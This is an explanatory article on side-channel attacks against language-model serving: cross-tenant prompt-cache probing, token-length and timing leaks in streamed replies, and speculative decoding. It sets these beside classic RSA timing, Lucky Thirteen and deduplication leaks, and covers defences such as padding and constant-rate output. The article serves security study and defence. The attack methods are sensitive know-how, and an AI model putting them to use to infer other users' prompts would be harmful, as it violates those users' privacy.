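# Side-channel attacks on machine-learning inference through shared serving infrastructure

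## Side channels and what a model server shares between users

A side channel leaks information from a computation through a by-product, such as how long the work took, rather than through its intended output. Side channels predate modern computers. According to a declassified US National Security Agency document, an engineer at Bell Telephone noticed in 1943 that spikes on an oscilloscope matched the decrypted text of an encrypting teletype. *Side-Channel Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, still describes equipment of that sort, covering leakage from "a physical cryptosystem" through timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions.

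Much of the later research needs no oscilloscope, because a customer who shares a computer with others can sometimes learn about them by measuring only their own use of it. Companies that offer language models share machines among customers on a very large scale, and since 2024 researchers have shown that the speed of one person's reply can depend on what somebody else has recently sent.

A side-channel leak requires four things: a secret, a resource that the secret's owner shares with someone else, a property of that resource that varies with the secret, and an observer who can see it vary. If any of these is missing, there is no leak. Most defences therefore stop the sharing, hold the varying property constant, or keep the observer from measuring it.

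### Guessing piece by piece

A leak that answers only a yes-or-no question can still be useful to an attacker. *Hints for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 1983) describes an example from an operating system called Tenex. A Tenex program could ask for access to another user's directory by supplying the directory's password. The system compared the supplied password with the real one a character at a time, stopped at the first mismatch, and made the caller wait three seconds after a wrong answer to prevent rapid guessing. But an unforeseen interaction with the way Tenex reported memory errors let the caller find out whether the comparison had got past a given character. The password was the secret, and the caller's memory, which the system also read, was the shared resource. The kind of error returned depended on the secret, and the calling program could see it.

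Tenex characters had 7 bits and so 128 possible values. If a guesser can learn only whether a whole ten-character password is correct, there are 128^10, or about 1.2 × 10^21, possibilities, and the guesser has to try half of them on average. Confirming each character before moving on to the next reduces this to at most 10 × 128 = 1,280 guesses, or 640 on average. At three seconds for each wrong guess, the average search takes about half an hour with character-by-character confirmation and 56 trillion years without it.

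Whether an attack is practical depends on how much of the secret each leak confirms. If Tenex had revealed matches two characters at a time, guessing a ten-character password would have taken at most 5 × 128², or 81,920, attempts. At five characters a time, the worst case would have been 2 × 128^5, or about 69 billion, attempts, which would take about 6,500 years at three seconds each. The first published timing attack, in 1996, also recovered cryptographic keys piece by piece, so the total work was the sum of the work for each piece.

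### How a server answers a request

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. The software that runs a model for many people at once is a serving engine; vLLM and SGLang are two widely used ones. The first thing users share is the hardware. *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*, an engineering account by Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov from the network company Cloudflare, puts the weights of the open model Kimi K2.5 at about 560 gigabytes. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, holds about 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone take up most of the memory of eight of them. Every customer uses that one copy, so nobody has to rent eight GPUs for a few questions a day. But customers also have to contend with other people's traffic, as *Powering the agents*, by Chen, Flansburg and colleagues, acknowledges. Each customer is a tenant,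 someone who shares a machine or service with others who have no reason to trust each other.

The engine processes a request in two phases. In prefill, it passes the whole prompt through the model and produces the first token of the reply. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. During prefill, the model computes two sets of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which it uses to relate later tokens to that one. These stored numbers are called the KV cache. In an example from OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, they already contain the connection between "river" and "bank", so the model only has to relate new words such as "cloudy" to them. The numbers for each token depend only on the tokens up to that point, so two prompts with the same beginning produce the same KV cache for that beginning, even if different users sent them. The engine can keep the numbers from the first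 prompt and reuse them for the second instead of computing them again, which is called prompt caching. A request is a cache hit if the KV cache for its beginning is already stored, and a cache miss if it is not.

vLLM stores the KV cache in blocks of 16 tokens. It labels each block with a fingerprint that it computes from the block's tokens and from the label of the block before, so a new prompt can reuse stored blocks only from its first token up to the first block that differs. The blocks are bulky. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SMetric*, calculate that one request of 128,000 tokens occupies about 32 gigabytes with Qwen3-32B, a popular open model. Engines therefore move blocks out of GPU memory into ordinary memory and then into slower storage, and Cloudflare's engineers describe a store from which any machine in a cluster can fetch what another machine computed.

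Blocks can stay available for between about five minutes and 24 hours, according to provider descriptions collected in *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026). In the two hours of traffic that Wang and colleagues recorded for *SMetric*, about 90% of reuses came within roughly 100 seconds, although so short a recording will have missed the latest ones. Long retention seems to add few hits in traffic of this kind, and it gives an observer more time.

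*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) reports the time to first token, the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the reply, for a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Reusing a stored beginning of 2,119 tokens cut it from 149.6 milliseconds to 32.8. When Anthropic introduced prompt caching in 2024, it reported a fall from 11.5 seconds to 2.4 for a 100,000-token prompt. Providers pass part of the saving on to customers. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* currently lists reused tokens at 2.5% to 10% of the normal input price, depending on the model, and OpenAI discounts them by up to 95%. OpenAI calculates that, at its usual rates, processing a common beginning for ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once, compared with ten times without caching.

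If unrelated tenants share such a cache, it has all four parts of a side channel. The secret is the text one tenant sent, the shared resource is the cache, the signal is the time to first token, which varies with what the cache holds, and the observer is any other tenant who sends a prompt and times the reply. Sometimes the observer doesn't need to time anything, because the usage record returned with the reply lists how many tokens came from the cache.

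Published traces suggest that providers mostly don't have to share the cache between strangers to get these savings. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KVCache Cache in the Wild*, studied production traffic at the Chinese cloud provider Alibaba. With unlimited storage, 62% of the blocks in a consumer trace and 54% in a business trace could have come from a cache, but hits between different users were rare. Reuse is higher for agents, which are programs in which a model works through a task over many calls. It exceeds 80% in the *SMetric* traces from May 2026, and about two thirds of that reuse is within a single session. A further 18–20% of the reuse came from system prompts, the standing instructions that an agent product sends at the start of each session. These are the part most likely to be shared between customers.

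Cache reuse across sessions can still be reuse by a single user, because one customer's program can open thousands of sessions that each start with the same instructions. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) found two workloads in which every hit crossed a session boundary, one of them a business trace from Alibaba's Qwen models. In the 2025 business trace, requests with no earlier turn to draw on produced 97% of the hits, and the great majority still reused something the same user had sent.

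Decode adds a different kind of sharing, in which one pass through the model serves several users. The engine makes another pass for each new token, using the KV cache to avoid recomputing everything before it. Every pass still has to read the weights from memory, and doing that for one user's single token would leave most of the chip's arithmetic units idle. The engine therefore computes a batch of requests, often from different users, in one pass. A GPU needs a large batch to be well used, and big services can easily fill one. In the *SMetric* traces, an average of more than 40 requests per minute arrived for each running copy of the model. The time a pass takes depends on all the requests in its batch.

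The scheduler decides which requests go into the next pass. Sun and Xiao read the code and documentation of ten serving engines and found that all of them work in steps and by default admit waiting requests in order of arrival, usually up to a fixed budget of tokens per step. With vLLM's defaults on the GPU they used, a step holds at most 2,048 tokens and 256 requests. Each reply in progress uses one token of that budget, waiting prompts use the rest, and a prompt that does not fit continues in the next step. If any work is waiting, the next step begins as soon as the last one ends. This keeps expensive chips busy, but it also puts different tenants' requests in one queue, where a long prompt from one tenant delays the first token of the next request.

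Services that run many copies of a model use a router to choose which copy handles each request. Many routers favour the machine that already holds the matching KV cache, because reusing it avoids a full prefill. Wang and colleagues found in *SMetric* that this can overload some machines while others stand idle. This routing also means that the text of a request influences which machine it runs on, and so which users' requests it shares that machine with.

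### Deciding what counts as a leak

A trust domain is a set of users who may safely learn about each other's requests. Providers commonly treat each paying account as one trust domain. OpenAI does not share caches across organizations, and Anthropic, on some platforms, also separates the workspaces within an organization. Sun and Xiao object that relays, resellers and applications often serve many end users through a single account, and the provider cannot tell those users apart. OpenAI leaves that problem to the businesses concerned. It suggests that they give each customer a separate cache key, partly to prevent "cache-hit probing", in which someone submits candidate prompts to learn what others have sent.

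Such an observer wants to know whether someone else recently sent a particular text. This membership question is the easiest one to answer using a shared cache. Guessing an unknown text piece by piece, as in the Tenex password attack, is much harder when the cache uses blocks of 16 tokens, because a block reveals nothing until all 16 are right. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, Addagada calculates that there are about 10^83 possible blocks. But someone who already has the text can check whether it is in the cache with a single request. Larger blocks therefore make unknown text harder to reconstruct but don't stop an observer from confirming known text. Much business writing falls between these cases, because a form with public wording leaves only a few fields to guess.

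Observers make mistakes because networks and other users' traffic disturb the timing. Their performance is usually measured by the advantage, which is the probability that an observer answers "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the probability of that answer when it is not. For example, an observer who answers "cached" for 90 of 100 cached texts and 15 of 100 uncached texts has an advantage of 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. An observer who always answers "cached" has an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, as does one who tosses a coin.

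Subtracting the false alarms matters because plain accuracy can mislead. If the cache holds one candidate text in a hundred, an observer who always answers "not cached" is right 99% of the time but has learned nothing. Advantage can also mislead, because it doesn't account for how rare cached texts are. If the observer with an advantage of 0.75 tests 1,000 candidates, ten of which are cached, the expected result is nine correct reports of "cached" and about 149 false ones. A high advantage is therefore much more damaging when the observer has good reason to suspect a particular text than when they are searching a long list of unlikely ones.

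The largest advantage an observer can achieve with any method of analysis is the total variation distance between two probability distributions, one for what the observer might see if the text is in the cache and one for what they might see if it is not. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If a reply is fast 90% of the time when the text is cached and 15% of the time when it is not, the distance is ½ × (|0.90 − 0.15| + |0.10 − 0.85|) = 0.75, and nobody who sees only "fast" or "slow" can do better than the observer above.

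When that distance is zero for every observer, the system has the property of noninterference: nothing one user does changes anything another user can observe. No shared queue can strictly satisfy this, because any long prompt delays the people behind it. Sun and Xiao use a narrower version that allows the volume of traffic to show but not its content. They compare a case in which a tenant sends a certain text with one in which the same tenant sends an equally long text that nobody else has, everything else being equal. A secure server must give the other tenants the same distribution of observations in both cases. The requirement covers the arrival time of each token of every later request, along with its content, its billing and any refusal, so a server can't meet it just by delaying the one reply that hit the cache.

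The proofs assume that how long a step takes depends on the number of tokens and requests in it, not on the content of the text. This assumption excludes mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their many sub-networks based on the token's content.

Sun and Xiao prove that, if the provider's software reads content only to look it up in the cache, a bound on how well an observer can test membership also limits what the observer can learn about an unknown text. Suppose the secret is one of several candidates of equal length that differ in one segment, and the observer's membership advantage on any such segment is at most ε. An observer whose best blind guess is right with probability p can then be right with probability at most p + (1 − p) × 2ε. With p = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the chance rises from 10% to at most 11.8%. If the candidates differ in several segments, the 2ε term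 grows in proportion to the number of those segments.

In a direct leak, a fault gives one user's data to another, as when a server passes on memory that still holds somebody else's text. The recipient doesn't have to infer anything or estimate an error rate. In a side channel, the engine works as designed and gives each user only their own reply, but an observer infers information about other users. Precautions against one can therefore be useless against the other. OpenAI points out that its cache holds key and value numbers rather than the prompts themselves, and that it may keep those numbers encrypted. This helps if somebody gets hold of the storage, but not against a tenant who only times their own requests.

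## Response times that depend on a secret: RSA servers and streamed model replies

Response times have concerned cryptographers since 1996, when Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that someone who times enough private-key operations can work out the key. RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two widely used cryptographic systems, both raise a number y to a secret power x, which is the key, and keep the remainder after division by a public number n. An eavesdropper can learn y.

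Multiplying y by itself x times would take far too long, so software works through the binary digits of x instead. For each digit it squares a running result, and if the digit is 1 it also multiplies by y. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, so when x is 13 the running result goes from y to y^3, y^6 and finally y^13. A 1 takes longer to process than a 0, so the total time depends on the key.

The total time by itself would reveal little, perhaps roughly how many 1s the key contains. But the time each multiplication takes also varies slightly with the numbers involved. An attacker who knows y and the design of the software can calculate how long the next multiplication would take for that y. Over many different values of y, the total times will tend to follow those predictions if the next key digit is 1, but not if it is 0, because the software then skips the multiplication.

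Kocher tested this on RSAREF, a cryptographic toolkit, running on a 120 MHz Pentium. An exponentiation took about 420 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of only 0.235 milliseconds. Suppose 127 steps of the calculation are unknown and each adds one unit of variance to the total time. Subtracting the predicted time of a correctly guessed step reduces the variance to 126 units, while subtracting the time of a wrongly guessed step adds unrelated variation and raises it to 128. The attacker needs many timings to detect this difference reliably. With j timings and w unknown steps, the chance that the correct guess gives the smaller variance is about Φ(√(j / (2(w − 1)))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 250 timings this is Φ(√(250/252)), or 84%, and Kocher measured 88.5%. By the same formula, 1,000 timings would give about 98%.

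After a wrong guess, the predictions for later steps stop matching the timings, so the attacker can go back and correct it. The attacker reuses the same timings for every step, and later steps are easier because less unexplained variation remains. RSAREF processed the key two bits at a time, so a 256-bit exponent has 128 pairs with four candidates each. The attack takes 512 trials if the attacker never has to go back, compared with about 10^77 possible keys. The Tenex password attack reduced the number of guesses in the same way.

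### From smartcards to web servers

For some years most people in the field thought that timing attacks threatened only simple devices such as smartcards, because a busy server's other work would hide the timing differences. OpenSSL, the encryption library that many web servers used, was also protected by accident. RSA's public number n is the product of two secret primes, p and q, and OpenSSL did the calculation separately for each prime because that is up to four times faster. Kocher's attack simulated the steps of the calculation, which an attacker can't do here without knowing the primes.

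*Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (Brumley and Boneh, 2003) showed that the faster method also leaked information through its timing. OpenSSL sometimes needed an extra subtraction to bring an intermediate result back below the secret prime q. These subtractions became more frequent as the number sent for decryption approached a multiple of q from below, and were much rarer just above it. OpenSSL also chose between a fast and a slow multiplication routine according to the lengths of the numbers, which pushed the time in the opposite direction. The two effects did not cancel exactly, so an attacker could tell from the decryption time whether a number was above or below q. The attack narrowed down q one binary digit at a time and needed only the first half of the digits, because a known algebraic method supplies the rest.

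They attacked an Apache web server in another building, about half a mile away and behind three routers. A typical attack on a 1024-bit key took about 1.4 million queries and two hours. The timing difference they were looking for was around 0.05% of the decryption time, but they could repeat each measurement until the network noise averaged out. The attack also worked between two programs on one computer and between two virtual machines, simulated computers that share one physical machine but are supposed to be isolated from each other.

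They also found that testing a server for leaks is unreliable. Adding six instructions that did nothing except shift the code's position in memory changed the time difference for one bit of the key from negative to positive. Compiling OpenSSL without optimisation reduced the number of queries below 359,000. A server that seems safe in one test may therefore become vulnerable after a minor update.

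### Blinding and constant-time code

Adding a random delay to each reply is a weak defence when the secret stays the same. Kocher estimated that the number of timings an attacker needs grows with the square of the noise. If 1,000 timings are enough when the noise has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, raising it 100-fold to one second raises the number needed 10,000-fold, to 10 million. That much noise would require an average delay of several seconds per operation, and a patient attacker could still succeed.

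Constant-time code removes the variation instead of hiding it. Its duration and memory accesses do not depend on secret data, so it cannot skip a step because a secret digit is 0. A password check written this way reads every character even after finding a mismatch, which would have fixed the flaw in Tenex. Constant-time RSA is harder to write. Brumley and Boneh point out that a programmer can add a dummy subtraction whenever the real one is unnecessary, but the compiler may delete it because nothing uses the result. Processor caches and instructions of variable duration can also reintroduce timing differences that the source code doesn't show. Alternatively, a program can hold every answer until a fixed time has passed, but that time must be long enough for the slowest case.

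Kocher's preferred defence was blinding, which Brumley and Boneh still recommended in 2003. Blinding lets the decryption time vary but makes it depend on a number the attacker doesn't know. Let e be the public RSA exponent and d the private one, so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original. To decrypt g, the server picks a random r, decrypts r^e × g to get r × g^d, and divides by r to get g^d. The attacker knows g but not r, and so can't predict how long any step should take.

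Kocher put the extra work of blinding at two squarings and two multiplications, about 1% of the 352 such operations in the exponentiation he timed. Brumley and Boneh cite a slowdown of 2–10%, depending on the implementation. Blinding needs a good source of random numbers, and the average time can still show roughly how many 1s the key contains. OpenSSL already offered blinding as an option, but common applications left it off. From version 0.9.7b, OpenSSL used it by default, which defeated Brumley and Boneh's attack.

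### Lucky Thirteen

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, shows how a side channel can return after the protocol's designers thought they had closed it. One of its older modes, CBC, encrypts data in fixed-size blocks, so the sender fills out the last block with padding. The receiver decrypts the message, removes the padding and then checks an authentication code, a short fingerprint that reveals tampering. An attacker who alters an encrypted message and learns whether the resulting padding is valid gains a little information about the original text, and can recover all of it by repeating the process. This works because the receiver must process the padding before it can check for tampering. In ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013), the engineer Adam Langley describes this as TLS doing authentication and encryption the wrong way round.

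The designers responded by having the receiver carry out the authentication check even if the padding was wrong, so that both kinds of failure took about the same time. In 2011 Paterson and two colleagues proved the design secure, assuming that an attacker could not tell the cause of a failure. Two years later AlFardan and Paterson showed that real implementations did not satisfy this assumption. The receiver computes the authentication code in chunks, and a message with slightly more valid padding could need one chunk fewer, which shortened the check by a few hundred processor cycles, or about a tenth of a microsecond.

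Such a small difference is hard to measure. The simplest form of the attack needed about 8.4 million TLS sessions to recover one block of text. The attacker had to be on the same local network as the server, and the victim's software had to send the same text each time. About 524,000 sessions were enough if the text used only the restricted alphabet common in web cookies. AlFardan and Paterson said the attack did not seriously endanger ordinary users in that form, but they considered it fully practical against DTLS, a variant that doesn't end the session after an error. An independent cryptographer, writing in Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2013), rated even the DTLS version borderline.

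OpenSSL and several other projects released patches in February 2013. AlFardan and Paterson rejected random delays, because an attacker can average them out, and recommended replacing CBC mode with ciphers that combine encryption and authentication. Patching CBC mode was difficult, and in 2015 Paterson and Martin Albrecht described a variant of the attack that worked against Amazon's implementation despite its existing countermeasures against timing attacks.

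### Watching a reply arrive

Language models leak information through TLS in a different way. Most chat services stream their replies, sending one or a few tokens at a time, as soon as the model produces them. TLS hides the content of each piece but adds only a constant amount to its length. Anyone who can see the encrypted packets can record their sizes and arrival times without breaking the encryption or sending anything to the server.

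The observer here is on the network between the user and the service, and could be an internet provider, a government or somebody on the same café wifi. It shares the user's connection and need not be another tenant of the model server. Giving each customer a separate KV cache would not stop this observer, and a tenant could still probe a shared cache if packet sizes were hidden.

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, used packet sizes to estimate how many characters each token contained. In an example from Cloudflare, the packet with "Port" was 95 bytes long and the next one, with "ug", was 93. Many different texts can fit the same list of lengths. For example, there are nearly 800,000 ways to complete "She has a ___ and a ___" with a four-letter and a five-letter noun. Weiss and colleagues therefore trained a language model to turn sequences of lengths into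 sentences. The model used the previous sentence as context and had learned the assistant's style from sample replies, which tend to repeat the same phrases.

Weiss and colleagues accurately reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53%. Their preprint had given 29% and 55%, the figures Cloudflare quoted at the time. Cloudflare could reproduce the published examples, but accuracy varied widely when its engineers tried other prompts and models. The leak was real, but someone reading a particular reconstructed reply could not know whether it was accurate.

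*Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* explains that in March 2024 Cloudflare began adding a string of random length to every piece of a streamed reply. It padded replies from other companies' models that pass through its gateway the same way. Customers did not have to change their software.

### Speculative decoding

Padding the packets hides their sizes but not their timing, which can also depend on the text. A large model normally needs one pass to produce each token, but it can check several proposed tokens in a single pass that takes hardly longer. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. The large model accepts the draft up to the first token it disagrees with and replaces that token with its own, and the small model resumes drafting from there. This can double the large model's speed.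 The gain is greatest for predictable text, such as a list of consecutive numbers, so a fast stretch of a reply shows that the small model guessed well. As with the multiplications in RSA, the software saves time by skipping work, and how much it can skip depends on the data.

Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, tested five techniques of this kind on open-source software. They could tell from the timing of encrypted packets alone whether a simulated user was asking for medical advice or programming help. After several exchanges, they were right in 89.5% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the technique.

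Carlini and Nasr also found signs of the same optimisations in commercial services. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered easy and hard questions at the same speed, a preview version from the following winter was 10% faster on easy questions, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast on them. On the ChatGPT website, they used the packet times and sizes of a single reply to distinguish programming from medical questions, with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. When they asked for stories in ten languages, they identified the language about half the time, compared with one time in ten by guessing.

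Those tests gave the observer a short list of possibilities, which a real eavesdropper would rarely have. Timing patterns recorded for GPT-3.5 became useless after about a month, probably because OpenAI changed how it served the model, while those for Anthropic's Claude 3 models still worked. Providers have since replaced all of these models, but speculative decoding has continued to leak information. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) found that it makes both packet sizes and timing depend on the text, and demonstrated attacks on public services.

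### Whisper Leak

The largest published measurement of these leaks in commercial services came from Microsoft in November 2025. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations about one sensitive subject, the legality of money laundering, from ordinary traffic. They wrote 100 versions of the question, sent each one 100 times to 28 models, and mixed them with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets and tested them on phrasings not used in training.

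Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the subject, and recall is the share of conversations about the subject that the classifier flags. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%, and the lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Packet sizes usually revealed much more than timing. On Mistral Large, classifiers using only packet sizes scored 100.0%, while those using only timing scored at most 64.3%.

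These results came from the streaming APIs that developers use, a year after Carlini and Nasr wrote that services had fixed the token-length leak. Perhaps the earlier fixes covered only the chat applications.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the subject, the classifier would find 5–20% of the relevant conversations with 100% precision for 17 models. This is the most alarming figure in the study, but it rests on little data. The published numbers are consistent with a test set of about 2,340 background questions. If none of these causes a false alarm, the projected precision is 100%. A single false alarm lowers it to 10.5%, even if the classifier finds half of the relevant conversations. With no false alarms in a test set of this size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in 780. At that rate, an eavesdropper would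 get about 13 false alarms for each relevant conversation in the traffic, detected or not.

McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting these projections conservatively. The test was also easier than real surveillance in one respect, because the background questions covered everything from rainbows to job screening, and few would have produced an answer resembling one about financial crime. On the other hand, the classifiers improved with more training data, and the study did not examine conversations with several exchanges, which would give an eavesdropper more information.

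McDonald and Bar Or tried three defences, and each helped somewhat. Random padding reduced the attack's score for GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's servers from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time reduced the score for the same model on OpenAI's servers from 98.2% to 94.8%, but worked much better for most of the other models tested. Inserting fake packets reduced the score from 98.1% to 93.3% and doubled or tripled the traffic. Although the remaining scores look high, McDonald and Bar Or judged that padding probably made the attack impractical with current techniques.

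The researchers notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of a reply, much as Cloudflare did. Other providers declined to act or never replied. All the measurements for the 28 models predate the fixes.

Random noise is probably a better defence for streamed replies than it was for RSA. An RSA server uses the same private key for every connection, so an attacker can time it a million times and average out the noise. A model usually generates a given reply only once, so an eavesdropper gets one noisy recording of it. But a long reply contains hundreds of packets, and a classifier can combine weak evidence from all of them.

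### The price of a constant rate

Constant-time code is normal in cryptography partly because running times vary little even without it. In Kocher's measurements, the standard deviation was less than 0.06% of the average duration, so making every operation take as long as a slow one would have added very little time. The key length fixes the number of steps in advance, and a web server needs only one RSA decryption to open a connection, so the difficulty is mostly in writing the code correctly.

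For text generation the variation is much larger, and much of it comes from deliberate optimisations. A provider could switch off speculative decoding, but each token would then need a full pass through the large model, which would halve the speed if speculation had doubled it. Delaying cache hits until they look like misses would likewise remove the time savings that the cache is there to provide. Blinding has no obvious equivalent either. RSA's algebra lets a server scramble its input and unscramble the result with little computation, but nobody knows a comparably efficient way to do that with a prompt. Carlini and Nasr list several optimisations, such as using less precise numbers, that speed up every token equally and so reveal nothing through timing.

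Carlini and Nasr propose making only the output timing constant. The model runs as fast as it can, but the server sends one message at fixed intervals. If no token is ready, it sends an empty message, and if several are ready, it sends one and holds the rest. With a message every 10 milliseconds, users notice essentially no delay, but the service sends 50% to 300% more data. With one every 80 milliseconds, the extra data falls below 10% and each token arrives 4 to 13 milliseconds later. They consider this a modest overhead. The longer interval is less attractive for a service that competes on speed, because a 500-token answer takes 40 seconds even if the model could generate it faster.

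The messages must also all be the same size, and even then the end of the stream reveals the reply's length, which can be informative. McDonald and Bar Or cite research in which the number of tokens in a translation revealed the language. To hide the length completely, a service would have to pad every reply with empty messages up to the longest length it allows. If the typical reply were 500 tokens and the limit 8,000, it would send 16 times as many messages as it needed.

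## Deduplicated storage and memory: one copy for many customers

RSA servers and streamed replies leak information because the time a job takes depends on its data. Storage services can leak information because they skip work that another customer's upload has made unnecessary. If a thousand customers back up the same film, the service needs to keep only one copy and can give each customer a pointer to it, a technique called deduplication.

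The savings from deduplication depend on how much data customers have in common. *Bandwidth-efficient Storage Services for Mitigating Side Channel Attack* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2017) cites a Microsoft survey of 857 desktop computers in which duplicates made up about 40% of personal data and 68% of data shared among users. *Drew Perttula and Attacks on Convergent Encryption* (Wilcox-O'Hearn, 2008) reports that merging identical files saved half the space on 585 Windows workstations at Microsoft, but would have saved only 0.1% for the customers of Allmydata, a commercial backup service.

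A service can remove duplicate files after they arrive, which saves disk space, or before the customer sends them, which also saves bandwidth. *Definitions for Plaintext-Existence Hiding in Cloud Storage*, by Boyd, Davies and colleagues, describes the second method. The customer's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and sends it first. If the server already has a file with the same hash, the software skips the upload. Customers can therefore learn from their own network traffic whether the service already had the file. EFF, the American digital-rights group, described this behavior in Dropbox as a side channel that reveals a single bit.

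### What a skipped upload reveals

*Side Channels in Cloud Services* (Harnik, Pinkas and Shulman-Peleg, 2010) describes three ways to exploit that bit. An observer could check whether anyone had stored an incriminating file, after which the police might be able to make the service name the owner. An observer could also guess the contents of a private document. Finally, two parties could send hidden messages through the presence or absence of an agreed file. Harnik and colleagues found that Dropbox and Mozy, another backup service, were vulnerable to the guessing attack.

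The signal is much clearer than a timing difference, because one upload shows whether a file is already in storage. But the observer can test a file only once, since the test stores the file and every later upload will match it. According to Zuo and colleagues, several services kept deleted files for at least 30 days, so deleting the file doesn't help much.

Ordinary encryption would stop the leak but also prevent sharing, because the same file encrypts to different data under different customers' keys. Convergent encryption preserves sharing by deriving the key from the file's hash, so identical files encrypt to identical data. The service can't read the files without the key, but it can still match them, and a customer can still detect the match.

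### A form letter with one blank

Wilcox-O'Hearn worked on Tahoe-LAFS, a storage system that used convergent encryption. He had planned to tell users that other people could recognise well-known files in their storage but learn nothing about their personal ones. On 16 March 2008, Drew Perttula and Brian Warner showed him that this was wrong. A bank letter, for example, might contain several pages of legal text and one account number. Someone who has received the same form letter knows everything except the number, and can try possible numbers until one produces a match.

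The letter's protection depends on how much of it the observer doesn't know, not on its length. Wilcox-O'Hearn points out that no program can measure this by inspecting the file, since it depends on what the observer has already seen. A personal document that follows a public template is the worst case, because it is sensitive enough to be worth guessing and nearly all of it is known in advance.

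Zuo and colleagues describe an example from Harnik and colleagues in which Alice wants to know the salary of her colleague Bob. She knows the wording of his payroll document and his employee number, and salaries at the company run from 5,000 to 15,000 in steps of 1,000. She tries to upload each of the 11 possible documents, and the one she doesn't have to upload contains Bob's salary. If the document also gave a start date that could be any day of a known year, there would be 11 × 365 = 4,015 possibilities. If it also contained a long random password, there would be too many to try.

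Tahoe-LAFS responded by mixing an added secret into each encryption key. Only people with the same secret produce matching encrypted files, so only they can test whether one of the others has stored a particular file. If each user has a private secret, the system still merges duplicates within a user's own files but not across users. Pulls (2012), in *(More) Side Channels in Cloud Storage*, similarly recommended that commercial services turn off deduplication between users by default.

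### The random threshold

Harnik and colleagues proposed a defence that keeps some of the savings from deduplicating across users. The server picks a secret random threshold for each file, between 2 and a maximum d. Until the number of uploads reaches the threshold, every customer has to send the whole file, and the server discards the extra copies. After that, customers skip the upload. An observer can still see when the skipping starts but can't easily tell whether another customer's upload counted towards the threshold.

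Suppose d is 20 and an observer uploads the same file until the service skips an upload. If nobody else has the file, the skip comes at the observer's 2nd to 20th upload, with a probability of 1/19 for each. If one other customer has it, the skip comes one upload earlier, at the 1st to 19th. A skip at any upload from the 2nd to the 19th is equally likely in both cases, so it doesn't help the observer tell them apart. The observer can be certain only if the skip comes at the 1st upload, which means somebody has the file, or at the 20th, which means nobody does. The observer's best advantage is therefore 1/19, or about 0.05, and in general it is 1/(d − 1).

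The advantage grows with the number of other holders. With five other holders, the skip would come up to five uploads earlier, and the advantage would be 5/19, or about 0.26. But a file held by five people reveals less about any one of them.

Boyd and colleagues proved that hiding whether a single file is present also protects documents with a few possible versions. A blind guess at Bob's salary has a 1/11 chance (9.1%) of being right. With d at 20, the threshold limits Alice's chance to 1/11 + 1/19, or 14.4%.

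The defence uses more bandwidth than ordinary deduplication but saves the same disk space. With d at 20, customers send a popular file ten times on average before the service starts skipping uploads. If a thousand people have the file, the defence still avoids 99% of the uploads. If only three people have it, they send it 2.84 times on average, compared with three times without deduplication and once with ordinary deduplication, so the defence loses 92% of the bandwidth saving. Most files have few copies. In the three collections that Zuo and colleagues examined, fewer than 1% of distinct files had more than ten.

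Their alternative works on chunks of about 8 kilobytes. Without a defence, the correct version of a payroll document would need no upload, and a wrong version would need one chunk. They add a random number of redundant chunks to hide the difference. At the safest setting, an observer can detect that a file of 60 chunks is already stored less than one time in 60, even by adding new material to get around the defence. Customers then upload about half of each matching file on average. A random threshold with the same risk would require about 30 complete uploads before any could be skipped. Randomising chunks therefore requires much less uploading for files with few owners, but it still gives up some of the saving from deduplication. *Side channels in deduplication* (Armknecht, Boyd and colleagues, 2016) proved a bound on how efficient a threshold scheme can be for a given level of security.

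### Memory pages shared between virtual machines

Cloud computers can deduplicate memory as well. A hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical machine, divides memory into pages, typically of 4 kilobytes. It can find pages with identical contents and keep one copy for all the virtual machines to read. When one of them writes to the page, the hypervisor first has to make a private copy, which slows the write. A tenant who notices a slow write can therefore infer that another virtual machine holds the same page, perhaps because it runs the same version of a program.

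VMware's version of this technique, in its ESXi hypervisor, is called Transparent Page Sharing. VMware changed it because of research that exploited the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Two virtual machines that share a physical page also share its cached copy. An observer in one can clear an item from the cache, wait, and then time how long it takes to read the item back. A fast read means that the other machine has used the item in the meantime.

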